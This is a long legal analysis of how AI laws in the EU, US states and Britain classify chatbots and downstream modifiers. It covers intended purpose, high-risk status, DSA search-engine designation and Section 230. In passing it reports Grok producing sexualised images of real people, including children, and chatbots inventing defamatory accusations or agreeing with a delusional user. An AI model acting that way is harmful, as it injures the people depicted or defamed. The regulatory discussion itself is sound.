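SB 53 treats downstream modifiers differently from the EU guidelines. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to meet its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Suppose one company trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and another modifies it with 5 × 10²⁵. The EU guidelines would normally make the second company a provider, because its modification used more than a third as much computation as the original training. In California it would probably not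 be a frontier developer, because its own computation is only half the threshold.

The California law requires all frontier developers to publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates' revenue, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered some companies that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a very large model, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

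New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it to resemble California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Articles from mid-2025 describe a test based on $100 million of training costs, but the agreed amendments use California's $500 million revenue figure instead.

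Colorado came closer to the behavioural test. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, put duties on developers and deployers of AI used for important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Anyone who deliberately changed a system counted as a developer if the change created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination, however little computation the change took. The legislature postponed the law to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189, a narrower law on automated decisions that is due to apply from 1 January 2027. Advice that predates the replacement needs checking against the new text.

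Federal law can override state law, which is called pre-emption. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but Congress can override state laws and courts can block them. A developer that says pre-emption has freed it from a state's rules should be able to name the federal statute or judgment it is relying on.

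## Checking what a stated purpose includes and excludes

The same software can carry different legal duties depending on the use its provider declares. A program that reads hospital notes may escape the strictest rules if its provider offers it for summarising them, but not if the provider offers it for choosing which patient a doctor sees first. The first step in checking such a declaration is to read the provision that gives it legal effect. The next is to compare the declaration with the product's design, its marketing and how customers use it.

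### Intended purpose and the high-risk list

The EU AI Act's high-risk class has two parts. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an assessment by an outside body. The second covers listed uses in eight areas. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who can have a loan.

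In 2026 the European Parliament and Council narrowed the first route. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes features meant only for convenience or efficiency. The new definition also covers any component whose failure would endanger people or property. Suppose a manufacturer adds an AI feature that dims a patient monitor's screen, and describes it as a battery saver. If a fault in the feature could hide an alarm, the definition would cover it despite that description.

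The provider's own words matter more for the listed uses, and its instructions and technical documentation count as well as its advertising. A "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is by definition outside the intended purpose.

Promising that a person will make the final decision does not change the purpose. According to an article on Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' commentary, human involvement does not affect the classification under the Commission's draft guidelines. Software that ranks job applicants has the same purpose even if a recruiter approves every ranking.

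### When a provider decides that a listed system is not high-risk

A listed system that poses no significant risk is exempt only if it meets at least one of four conditions in Article 6 of the Act (European Commission edition). The examples below follow Recital 53.

- **It performs a narrow procedural task**, such as spotting duplicate applications.
- **It improves the result of work that a person has already completed**, for instance by polishing the language of a finished document.
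- **It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them**, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews the result. A school could use such a system to check whether a teacher's marks are out of line with that teacher's usual grading.
- **It prepares for an assessment**, for example by translating or indexing the files that an official will read.

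A system cannot qualify for the exemption if it profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as their health, reliability or performance at work. A program that sorts job applications by date could qualify, but not one that sorts them by the applicants' likely performance.

The European Commission had proposed abolishing the duty to register exempted systems in the EU database, but the European Parliament and Council kept it, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", and shortened the form. Under the Commission's *Annex VIII*, as amended in 2026, the provider must still register its name, the system's name and status, its intended purpose, and the condition for exemption the provider relies on.

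The provider no longer registers a summary of its reasons or the countries where it sells the system. Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces the earlier version of the form, which included both. A journalist will therefore be able to see that a provider claimed "a narrow procedural task", but not the written assessment explaining that claim.

The registered purpose is still useful because anyone can compare it with the provider's advertising. If a provider registers a tool for "arranging applications by date" but advertises that it will "find your best candidates", at least one description is wrong. Under Article 80 of the Act, a national authority that suspects a system is misclassified can evaluate it and order the provider to comply. The provider also faces a fine if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. These duties take effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules.

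Honest providers may also struggle to classify their systems. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit organisation, assessed 106 AI systems used in companies. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be, and could not decide about the other 40%. It used drafts of the Act, before the final exemption and the Commission's guidelines existed, so the share of unclear cases may be different now. Because only one organisation assessed the systems, the study did not measure how often separate assessors disagree. A regulator could measure this by giving two teams the same files.

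### General-purpose chatbots and bans in the terms

A chatbot that can rank job applicants, mark exams and write poems has no single obvious purpose. Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk class just by stating a harmless purpose, or whether authorities may look at how people use the system. The Act required the Commission to issue guidelines by 2 February 2026, and the Commission published a draft on 19 May.

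The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address general-purpose systems whose providers present them as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The purpose of such a system "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases", particularly when those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A ban in the terms of service does not exclude a use if the provider's examples or product positioning promote it.

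The table applies the draft to three ways in which Brindle, the invented developer, might present its chatbot.

| What Brindle publishes | Likely result under the draft |
|---|---|
| "Use it for any task at work", with no exclusions | High-risk |
| The same slogan and a ban on ranking job applicants, but also a template for ranking CVs | High-risk, because the template contradicts the ban |
| Materials that all describe drafting and research, and all exclude the listed uses | Probably not high-risk |

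The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says the Commission's position amounts to a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that it "may set a high bar" for avoiding that classification. Many providers advertise their systems for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions, which relate to areas on the high-risk list.

The draft is less clear about a use that the provider consistently bans but customers are likely to try anyway. Gardhouse and colleagues read the draft to mean that a mere disclaimer has no effect when the provider's materials show that the high-risk use is feasible and foreseeable. Under the Commission's narrower wording, a bare disclaimer fails when the provider's overall presentation "provides for or promotes" the use. On that reading, if every document clearly banned the use, it would count as misuse even if the provider could foresee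 it.

A provider could also challenge the presumption itself. The Act defines purpose by what the provider specifies, so a company that never mentions recruitment could argue that recruitment is not part of its system's purpose. The obvious reply is that "any task at work" includes recruitment. Like the Commission's other guidelines, the draft is not binding.

### Should a ban in the terms count?

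The main argument against giving much weight to a provider's ban on certain uses is that the provider controls both the ban and the product. It writes the terms, designs the templates and collects subscriptions from recruiters who ignore the ban. If one sentence in the terms were enough to avoid the high-risk rules, providers could choose whether those rules applied to them. The UK Supreme Court refused to give Uber that kind of choice. Job applicants ranked by the chatbot have not agreed to the terms and usually cannot enforce them.

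Makers of general tools can argue that they cannot certify every use. The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions. The Act lists about 25 high-risk uses, and the EU has 24 official languages, so Brindle would need about 600 sets of tests to cover each use in each language.

Wang and colleagues support part of this reply. They explain that tests of a model's general capabilities are often a poor guide to its performance on a particular task, which also depends on how the customer prompts or fine-tunes it. They also note that the law does not hold telephone makers liable for crimes organised by phone. But they do not conclude that developers should be exempt, since developers keep access to the core of the system and can control what they release.

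EU product law requires providers to protect people under conditions of use that providers can reasonably anticipate, but not in every use that a customer might invent (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026, *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*).

The makers' reply is therefore convincing for uses that a company neither promotes nor could reasonably expect, but not when the company supplies a CV-ranking template, because it designed the template for that use. The hardest case is a company that bans a popular use but does not enforce the ban.

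Suppose Brindle checks 100,000 business chats and finds 2,000 that rank job applicants. Brindle can no longer call this use unforeseeable, although the finding does not prove that Brindle intended it. If Brindle did not warn those customers, close any accounts or train the chatbot to refuse, its ban on this use is weak evidence of the chatbot's real purpose.

### Intended use in US medical-device law

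In US medical-device law, the equivalent term is "intended use". Software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses the maker's "objective intent" from evidence that can include the maker's claims, the product's design and the circumstances of sale. Under a 2021 amendment to the FDA's rules, a company's knowledge that customers use its product for an unapproved purpose is not enough by itself to prove intent.

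The FDA may look beyond a company's label when it decides a product's intended use. In July 2025 it warned Whoop, a fitness band maker, that the band's blood pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device. Whoop called the feature a wellness tool. The FDA replied that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so a disclaimer could not change the feature's intended use.

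The FDA relaxed its guidance on general wellness products in January 2026. Some non-invasive products that estimate blood pressure can now count as wellness products if they are low-risk and their makers do not offer them for diagnosis or treatment. The maker's stated purpose matters more than it did in 2025, but it is still not enough to qualify a product that could injure its user. FDA guidance is not binding, and the FDA can change it again.

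The FDA also revised its guidance on decision-support software, which helps health professionals choose a diagnosis or treatment. By statute, such software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional check the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

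Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software generally had to offer several options to qualify. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

### Health features of general chatbots

The exemption for decision-support software covers only advice to professionals, so it does not apply to a chatbot for patients. The developer has to argue that the chatbot is not for diagnosis or treatment, or that it is a low-risk wellness product.

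ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, lets users connect their medical records and fitness apps. OpenAI says the feature is meant to support medical care, not replace it, and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The company also suggests using it to understand test results and prepare for appointments.

A developer can consistently say that its chatbot explains medical tests and does not diagnose disease, since explaining what a cholesterol test measures is not a diagnosis. The disclaimer is harder to defend if the chatbot reads someone's results and tells them which disease they probably have. A medical encyclopedia also links symptoms to diseases, but it does not apply that information to a particular reader's records.

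An investigator could test the disclaimer by giving a health chatbot 100 invented patient files and counting the replies that name a probable disease or advise a change of medicine. If 70 replies did so, that would be evidence that the design does not match the stated use. If the chatbot explained the patient's results in general terms and referred the user to a doctor in 98 cases, the disclaimer would be much more credible. The files should include leading questions, because patients will ask them. Some lawsuits against chatbot companies rely on state licensing laws, which are a separate matter.

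### Companion chatbots in California

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, depends less on the developer's intent. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The definition mentions human-like features and the ability to sustain a relationship over several conversations, so a developer cannot avoid the definition just by calling its chatbot an assistant.

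The law has three exclusions:

- bots that are "used only for" customer service, business operations, research within a company, technical assistance, or productivity and analysis related to source information;
- bots in video games that can discuss only the game, and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that do not sustain a relationship or tend to produce emotional responses.

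The word "only" makes it difficult for a general assistant to use the first exclusion. Even if just 3% of conversations with Brindle's chatbot were with lonely users who wanted company, Brindle could not accurately claim that people use the chatbot only for work. It could still argue that the chatbot does not meet the definition, for example because it keeps no memory between conversations and has no personality or name.

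If the chatbot remembers a user's divorce and asks about it the next day, it is probably a companion chatbot, even if Brindle sells it for writing emails. The law probably doesn't cover a version that answers questions only about a company's software. Brindle's store needs a separate check, because a user-made bot called "Your best friend" could be a companion chatbot even if Brindle's own chatbot is not.

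The operator of a companion chatbot must tell users it is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. The operator must also have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

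People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If 2,000 injured users each proved one violation, Brindle would owe at least $2 million. This gives a developer on the borderline a reason to comply even if it believes the law doesn't cover its chatbot.

### The hospital-software firm under two statements of purpose

The hospital-software firm could say that its application "shortens patients' notes for staff to read" or that it "shows which emergency patients a doctor should see first". The model and its fine-tuning could be the same in both cases.

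| Question | "Shortens patients' notes" | "Shows whom to see first" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the use on the AI Act's high-risk list? | No | Yes, as emergency triage |
| Can the firm exempt itself? | It does not need to | No, because ranking patients by their health is profiling |
| Is the application a medical device in the EU? | Possibly, if the summaries guide diagnosis or treatment | Very probably, and it would normally need an outside assessment |
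| Is it a medical device in the US? | Probably not, if it only condenses existing notes | Probably, since a doctor in an emergency may have no time to check the basis of the ranking |

The first statement is cheaper for the firm, so it deserves a closer check. Suppose 40 hospitals use the application under the first statement, and in 26 of them the emergency department's screen lists patients by an "urgency" score. The check should establish who created that score.

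If the firm built the score into the application, its technical documentation should describe it, and the firm's real purpose includes triage even though the contract refers to shortening notes. If each of the 26 hospitals built the score itself from exported summaries, the firm has a good argument that its purpose did not change, and each hospital may have become the provider of a new high-risk system under Article 25.

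The firm's sales materials could still undermine that argument. If its staff showed hospitals how to build the score, or the firm promised "shorter waits for the sickest patients" in a brochure, it promoted the use that its contract leaves out. An investigator should ask for the sales presentations and training videos as well as the contract, and check whether the firm made those presentations and videos before or after the first hospital added the score.

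## Deciding whether a chatbot is an intermediary or a search engine

A developer may claim that its chatbot is an intermediary, hoping the law will protect it from liability for harmful content. The same status can bring duties that most software companies do not have, such as yearly audits. Anyone assessing the claim should consider the protection and the duties separately, because the protection depends mainly on who supplied the harmful content, while the duties depend on the kind of service and the size of its audience.

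### What an intermediary gains and owes

Suppose a stranger on a discussion site falsely accuses a shopkeeper of theft. In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally stops the shopkeeper from suing the site over the post, even if the site knew about it and left it up. In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) protects the site only if it did not know about the illegal post or removed it promptly after finding out. The shopkeeper can sue the stranger in either place.

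| | EU: Digital Services Act | US: Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| What the shield covers | Information that users supply | Information that another person or company supplies |
| How a service loses it | By knowing of illegal content and failing to act, or by playing an active role in the content | By helping to create or develop the content |
| Duties attached to the status | Handling complaints about illegal content; audits and risk assessments for the largest services | Almost none |

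Claiming to be an intermediary costs a developer little in the US but can be expensive in the EU. Verfassungsblog cites two estimates of what the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act costs a single large platform each year: $150 million and €260 million. The lower figure comes from the research arm of a technology trade association, which has an interest in the subject.

Being classed as a search engine can also benefit a developer. According to Search Engine Journal, a Commission decision of July 2026 lets developers of chatbots with search functions obtain Google's search data if the chatbots meet the definition of a search engine in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology companies. The DSA's definition is closely similar, so a developer that asked for the data while denying that it ran a search engine under the DSA would have to explain why its chatbot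 met one definition but not the other.

### Hosting and search under the DSA

The DSA divides intermediaries into three kinds. A "mere conduit" transmits data, as a broadband company does. A caching service keeps temporary copies to speed up transmission. A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request, and becomes an online platform if it also spreads that information to the public for them.

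Pinsent Masons quote a definition of an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". The DSA does not specify which of the three kinds of intermediary service a search engine is. Lorente and Gardhouse report that the Council of the EU wanted to give search engines the same liability protection as caching services, but the final law left this out. They argue that search engines are hosts, because they store people's queries to personalise results.

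This argument may be enough to make a chatbot the host of its users' prompts, but it does not cover the chatbot's answers. Lorente and Gardhouse discuss an objection by the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that users request information from a model but hardly provide it. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that the output does not meet the definition of hosting. If a user pastes a libellous letter into a chatbot and stores the conversation, the developer can plausibly claim to host the letter, but not a libel that its model generated.

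A German case supports the same conclusion. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, over Grok's false statement about how the campaign group Campact funds itself.

### Is a service that writes answers a search engine?

Verfassungsblog argues that a chatbot's written answer should be treated as a search result because the words "in any format" do not require links. The article adds that chatbots scan websites on the user's behalf and name their sources when asked. It also cites the Commission's December 2025 decision to fine the social network X €120 million, in which the Commission looked at substance rather than formal labels to decide who was the "provider" of a service.

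The Verfassungsblog article cites research that links in chatbot answers attract 95.7% fewer clicks than links in traditional search results. This suggests that people use chatbots in place of search engines, which supports comparing the two. The article also treats the harm to publishers as a reason to read the definition of a search engine broadly. That argument is weaker, because the DSA puts services in its top tier according to their type and audience, and a service can harm newspapers without being a search engine.

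Lorente and Gardhouse cite better legal evidence, a recital in the EU AI Act describing a chatbot that searches the web and combines the results into a single answer. The recital says that such AI systems may be used to provide online search engines. They also answer the objection that ChatGPT cannot reach every website. Google does not index every page either, and the words "in principle" allow for sites that opt out or charge for access.

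Lorente and Gardhouse also make a more ambitious claim, that ChatGPT resembles a search engine even when it answers without searching the web, because the model's parameters work somewhat like an index. This is hard to fit to the definition of a search engine, which refers to searching websites. An index entry leads back to a page, but they acknowledge that nobody can trace a model's knowledge to specific sources.

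Critics of the search engine label think it stretches the idea of search too far. Joan Barata, a specialist in platform law, told Tech Policy Press that only some features of ChatGPT are strictly search, and that the law should distinguish help with searching from "the delivery of elaborated answers". Marco Bassini, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, argues in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that the law on intermediaries is based on the assumption that they are essentially neutral towards content produced by others, whereas a chatbot produces most of its content itself.

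Bassini's objection has some basis in the text, which defines a search engine as a type of "intermediary service". But it is a stronger argument against giving chatbots protection from liability than against giving them the duties. A developer whose chatbot writes the answers has more control over the risks than a search engine that only links to them, so it makes little sense to exempt the developer from assessing those risks. A court could still hold that the law's wording does not extend the duties to chatbots.

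### The designation of ChatGPT

The European Commission settled the question for its own purposes on 31 August 2026, when it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. In its release, the Commission reasoned only that ChatGPT can search the web and "hence" qualifies, and did not discuss whether a service that writes its own answers can be an intermediary.

OpenAI clearly exceeded the threshold of 45 million monthly EU users. It had declared an average of 159.1 million, about three and a half times as many. PPC Land (2026) compares this with 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Microsoft's Bing, until then the only services in the category. The Commission publishes such figures without endorsing how companies calculate them. For the six months to 30 September 2026, OpenAI reported 185.6 million, up from 120.4 million a year earlier.

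OpenAI said that it was preparing to meet the additional requirements (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026). It did not contest the description of ChatGPT as a hybrid service and search engine (Olaizola Rosenblat, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, 2026). By contrast, Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando challenged their designations before the EU's General Court, and both lost in 2025.

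**How much of ChatGPT the designation covers.** The Commission named "ChatGPT", but the 159.1 million figure counts only users of its search features. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision does not appear to separate the chatbot's functions. They compare this with Snapchat's designation, which covers the social network but not the messaging service.

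How ChatGPT is classified matters for conversations in which it never searches the web. Suppose a user with delusions talks to it every night and it keeps agreeing with the user. OpenAI must assess risks from its search engine and from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as one of these. Bassini considers it an open question whether the Commission will apply the DSA to the whole service. The case for covering the whole service is good where the same model and settings produce answers with and without a web search, because a fault in one kind of answer is likely to appear in the other.

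Lorente and Gardhouse would count every ChatGPT user towards the threshold, because ChatGPT can start a search without the user requesting one. The General Court's Zalando judgment partly supports this view. Zalando sold its own goods alongside those of outside sellers, and argued that only customers exposed to the outside sellers' goods should count. The court let the Commission count all 83 million customers, because Zalando could not separate those exposed to outside sellers' goods from the rest. A developer that records each search can identify which users' chats involved one, so it has a better argument than Zalando did for counting only those users.

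**What OpenAI must do.** The main additional duties are:

- assess systemic risks every year, and before launching any function likely to have a critical effect on them;
- take reasonable measures to reduce those risks, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, elections and users' mental well-being;
- undergo a yearly independent audit, by an auditor that OpenAI selects;
- give approved researchers access to data;
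- publish a searchable record of advertisements;
- offer at least one way of recommending content that does not rely on profiling the user.

Some of these duties are hard to apply to a chatbot. Olaizola Rosenblat suggests OpenAI might meet the last duty by letting users turn off the chatbot's memory of past conversations. But the chatbot will still shape its answers using details a user mentions in the current conversation, such as an illness, a job or a home town.

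Advertising raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in Europe a week before the designation, and it lets advertisers describe the conversations in which they want to appear. The DSA requires disclosure of the main criteria for targeting "particular groups of recipients", but OpenAI could argue that its advertisers target conversations, not groups of people. Olaizola Rosenblat wants the Commission to rule out this argument, since publishing the criteria would show whether a company had asked to appear beside discussions of health symptoms.

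The additional duties start to apply four months after OpenAI received notice of the designation. The Commission says this will be "by January 2027", and PPC Land says the end of December 2026. Until then, OpenAI has only the DSA's general duties, and it already runs a form for reporting illegal content. The maximum fine for breaking the DSA is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, compared with 3% for model providers under the AI Act.

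The designation places duties on OpenAI. It is often mistaken for protection, but it does not turn the chatbot's answers into somebody else's content. A person whom ChatGPT defames can still argue that OpenAI is responsible, and OpenAI would have a weak defence if it relied on the words "search engine" in a Commission press release.

### Grok inside X

A chatbot can also come under the DSA because of the service it is part of. In October 2025 the Commission said that large AI models could fall under the law if a company integrated them into another service, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. Three months later the Commission applied this idea to Grok, which people can use inside X. It had designated X as a very large online platform in 2023.

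In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children, so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images were generated and spread on X.

The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform. PPC Land explains that the Commission is also examining whether X sent it a risk report on those functions before deploying them. Such a report is required for any function likely to critically affect a designated service's risks.

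X's duties cover the design of its own service, and Grok was part of that design, so the Commission did not need to decide whether Grok was a search engine, a host or neither. This makes the case easier to classify than ChatGPT's. A developer in such a case gains nothing by arguing that its chatbot is not an intermediary.

Opening an investigation is not a finding that X broke the law. In December 2026, Vergnolle still described the case as a test of whether the EU can enforce the DSA. Verfassungsblog gives 18 to 24 months as the usual length of an investigation, which is slow for a regulator dealing with images that spread within hours. On that schedule, a decision would come between July 2027 and January 2028.

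If another designated social network embedded the chatbot made by Brindle, the invented developer, the network would have to assess the risks, even if hardly anyone used Brindle's own website. It could not do so without information from Brindle about the model's known failures, so the contract should require Brindle to supply that information before the launch and after each update.

### The gap in Britain's Online Safety Act

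Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 places its main duties on search services and on services where users can encounter each other's content. The regulator, Ofcom, said in November 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that search several websites or databases, and chatbots that users create and share with others. A chatbot that only talks to one person at a time and doesn't search could fall outside both groups, though the Act would still require age checks if the service published pornography.

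In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X, where users could share images altered by Grok. The following month Ofcom said the wording of the Act prevented it from investigating whether the stand-alone Grok service created illegal images, though it could look at age checks there. The same model could produce the same image on both services, but the main duties applied only where users could share it.

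The government announced in February 2026 that it would amend the Crime and Policing Bill to make all chatbot providers follow the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content. The announcement does not itself bind developers, so whether the gap in the Act's coverage of chatbots remains depends on the Act's current text and when any new duty takes effect. Brindle cannot rely on the gap for its search feature or its store of bots, because the Act already covered both kinds of service.

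### Section 230 and the question of who created the content

Section 230 protects an online service from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. It defines such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Two parties can therefore be responsible for the same content, and a service that helped develop it loses protection for that content. The protection also has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property law.

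The leading case on "development" is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Roommates.com matched people who had spare rooms with people looking for one. Before using the site, people had to select their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children from menus. The site also asked for their preferences on these points and used the answers to decide which listings to show. Two fair-housing groups sued Roommates.com for discrimination.

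A federal appeals court held that a website helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". Roommates.com had written the questions and required the answers, so it had no immunity for the questionnaire or for the search system that used the answers. It kept its immunity for an open comments box, where users could write anything. Losing immunity only allows a claim to go ahead, and the site won the lawsuit in 2012 because the same court decided that housing discrimination law did not cover the choice of a roommate.

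The judges gave two examples that help classify chatbots. An ordinary search engine does not contribute to discrimination when someone types "white roommate" into it. But an editor who removes "not" from a user's sentence "he did not steal the artwork" has created the libel, even though the user wrote all the other words.

Later courts applied Section 230's protection broadly to automated search. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search result placed the words "indecency with a child" next to a man's name, although the words came from a different case listed on the same web page. The court held that Google was protected because it had only reproduced extracts of someone else's text. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), another court protected Google when it turned locksmiths' false addresses into pins on a map. A developer can cite both cases to argue that presenting information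 in a new form does not create it.

### How lawyers and courts have treated generated text

The lawyer Jess Miers argued in 2023 that Section 230 should protect tools such as ChatGPT because their output depends on users' prompts and on text other people wrote. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh disagreed in *Large Libel Models?* (2023), arguing that when a company's program composes a false accusation, the claim against the company is over its own program's words, not over its decision to let someone else speak.

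Volokh has the better argument when a false statement appears in neither the prompt nor the sources. If a user asks "Who is Anna Berg?" and the chatbot invents a conviction for fraud, no other person supplied the accusation. Miers's argument works better when the chatbot closely summarizes a source or answers a prompt such as "say that Anna Berg is a thief", because the accusation comes from someone else.

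The Supreme Court has not decided whether Section 230 protects chatbot output. During a 2023 hearing about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated poetry or polemics would go beyond choosing or digesting other people's content and would not be protected, but a judge's remark in a hearing has no legal force. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who drafted Section 230, have also said that it does not cover generative AI, though courts give little weight to what lawmakers say long after passing a law.

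Two appeals courts disagree on the related question of whether Section 230 protects a platform's own choice of what to recommend. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the court held that it did not, because the recommendations were TikTok's own expression. In *M.P. v. Meta* (February 2025), the court held that Section 230 protected Facebook, because arranging users' posts by algorithm was part of publishing them. Even the second ruling concerned posts that users had written, so it gives a chatbot's developer only limited help.

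The best-known chatbot rulings of 2025 addressed other questions. In May, a Georgia court rejected radio host Mark Walters's libel claim in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters faced accusations of embezzlement. OpenAI won partly because the journalist did not believe the answer, ChatGPT warned users about errors, and Walters had suffered no loss. That month, a Florida judge allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death, to continue. The developer had relied on the constitutional right to free speech rather than Section 230. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

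OpenAI did include Section 230 among its defences in November 2025, in a suit by the parents of another teenager. The developer in *Walters* won without Section 230, so that case is not evidence that Section 230 applies. A lawyer who finds a chatbot case that the developer won should check which defence succeeded.

### Does making a model safer weaken the shield?

Developers usually train a model first on a large body of text, and then on examples and ratings that teach it to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley, all then at Stanford, warned that the more a developer shapes its model's output, the harder it may be to call that output other people's information. A developer that took less care might then have a better defence.

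Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 partly to remove an incentive of this kind. The year before, a New York court had held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable as a publisher because it moderated its message boards. A rival that did not moderate had escaped liability. One reply to the Stanford paper is therefore that courts should not read the law in a way that restores the incentive. Another part of Section 230 protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, although removing a user's post differs from training a model to write.

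Another reply is that the *Roommates.com* test turns on whether the company contributed to what makes the content illegal. Suppose Brindle's model makes false accusations in eight of every 1,000 answers about real people before safety training, and in two afterwards. It would be odd to say the training contributed to the remaining two. But training that rewards confident answers, or agreement with the user, could count as a contribution if it makes false accusations more common. An investigator should find out what each stage of training rewarded and compare the model's errors before and after that stage.

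The warning is also somewhat weaker because a model composes its answers with or without safety training. A developer that skipped safety training would still struggle to name anyone else who wrote an accusation the model invented. Its product would be less safe, and it would have only a slightly better argument for a legal protection that it probably does not have.

### Brindle's search feature

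Brindle's web search has 50 million monthly users in the EU, so the Commission could designate the chatbot as a very large online search engine. After the ChatGPT decision, Brindle would have little chance of persuading the Commission that written answers are not search results. If its turnover were €400 million, the maximum fine under the DSA would be €24 million, compared with €15 million for breaking a model provider's duties under the AI Act.

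The method of counting would matter if Brindle's search were less popular. With 30 million search users and 70 million chatbot users, Brindle would be below the threshold by OpenAI's method and above it by Lorente and Gardhouse's. The Commission would need Brindle's records of when the chatbot searched and for whom.

In the US, the audience is irrelevant and the answer can change from one sentence to the next.

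| What Brindle's search feature displays | Who supplied the harmful part? | Brindle's claim to the Section 230 shield |
|---|---|---|
| A false sentence quoted from a newspaper, with a link | The newspaper | Strong |
| An accurate summary of the newspaper's false story | Mainly the newspaper, though Brindle's model chose the words | Arguable |
| "Guilty of fraud", where the newspaper printed "cleared of fraud" | Brindle's model | Weak, as with the editor who removed "not" |
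| An accusation that appears in none of the pages found | Brindle's model | Weak |

The most useful evidence is a copy of the web pages as they were when the chatbot retrieved them. Without it, nobody can tell whether the error came from a page or from the model. A link beneath an answer is not enough, because the linked page may not support the answer. If Brindle claims to have passed on someone else's information but kept no record of what it retrieved, a court has good reason to doubt the claim.

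### The bots in Brindle's store

Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that OpenAI's custom GPTs meet the DSA's definition of an online platform when any registered user can find and open them. The same reasoning applies to Brindle's store. Its €5 subscription makes no difference if everyone who pays gets access automatically.

With three million monthly EU users, the store would be an online platform far below the threshold for the strictest tier. Brindle would still have to let people report illegal bots, give reasons when it removes one and handle complaints from bot makers. If someone reported that a bot's description was libellous and Brindle ignored the report, it could lose its protection as a host.

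In the US, Section 230 should protect Brindle if the maker of the debt-advice bot falsely describes a rival adviser as a convicted fraudster on the bot's page. Brindle also has a good argument for protection if the model merely repeats that accusation from the maker's instructions, but not if the model invents it.

Brindle's forms need checking as well as its model. Suppose Brindle required everyone making a bot for landlords to choose from a menu which kinds of family the bot should turn away. The makers would select the answers, but Brindle, like Roommates.com, would have written the question and built the system that acted on the answers. Brindle would be in a far better position if it instead provided an empty box marked "instructions", even if some landlords typed the same preferences into it.

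## Deciding whether a chatbot is a product or a service

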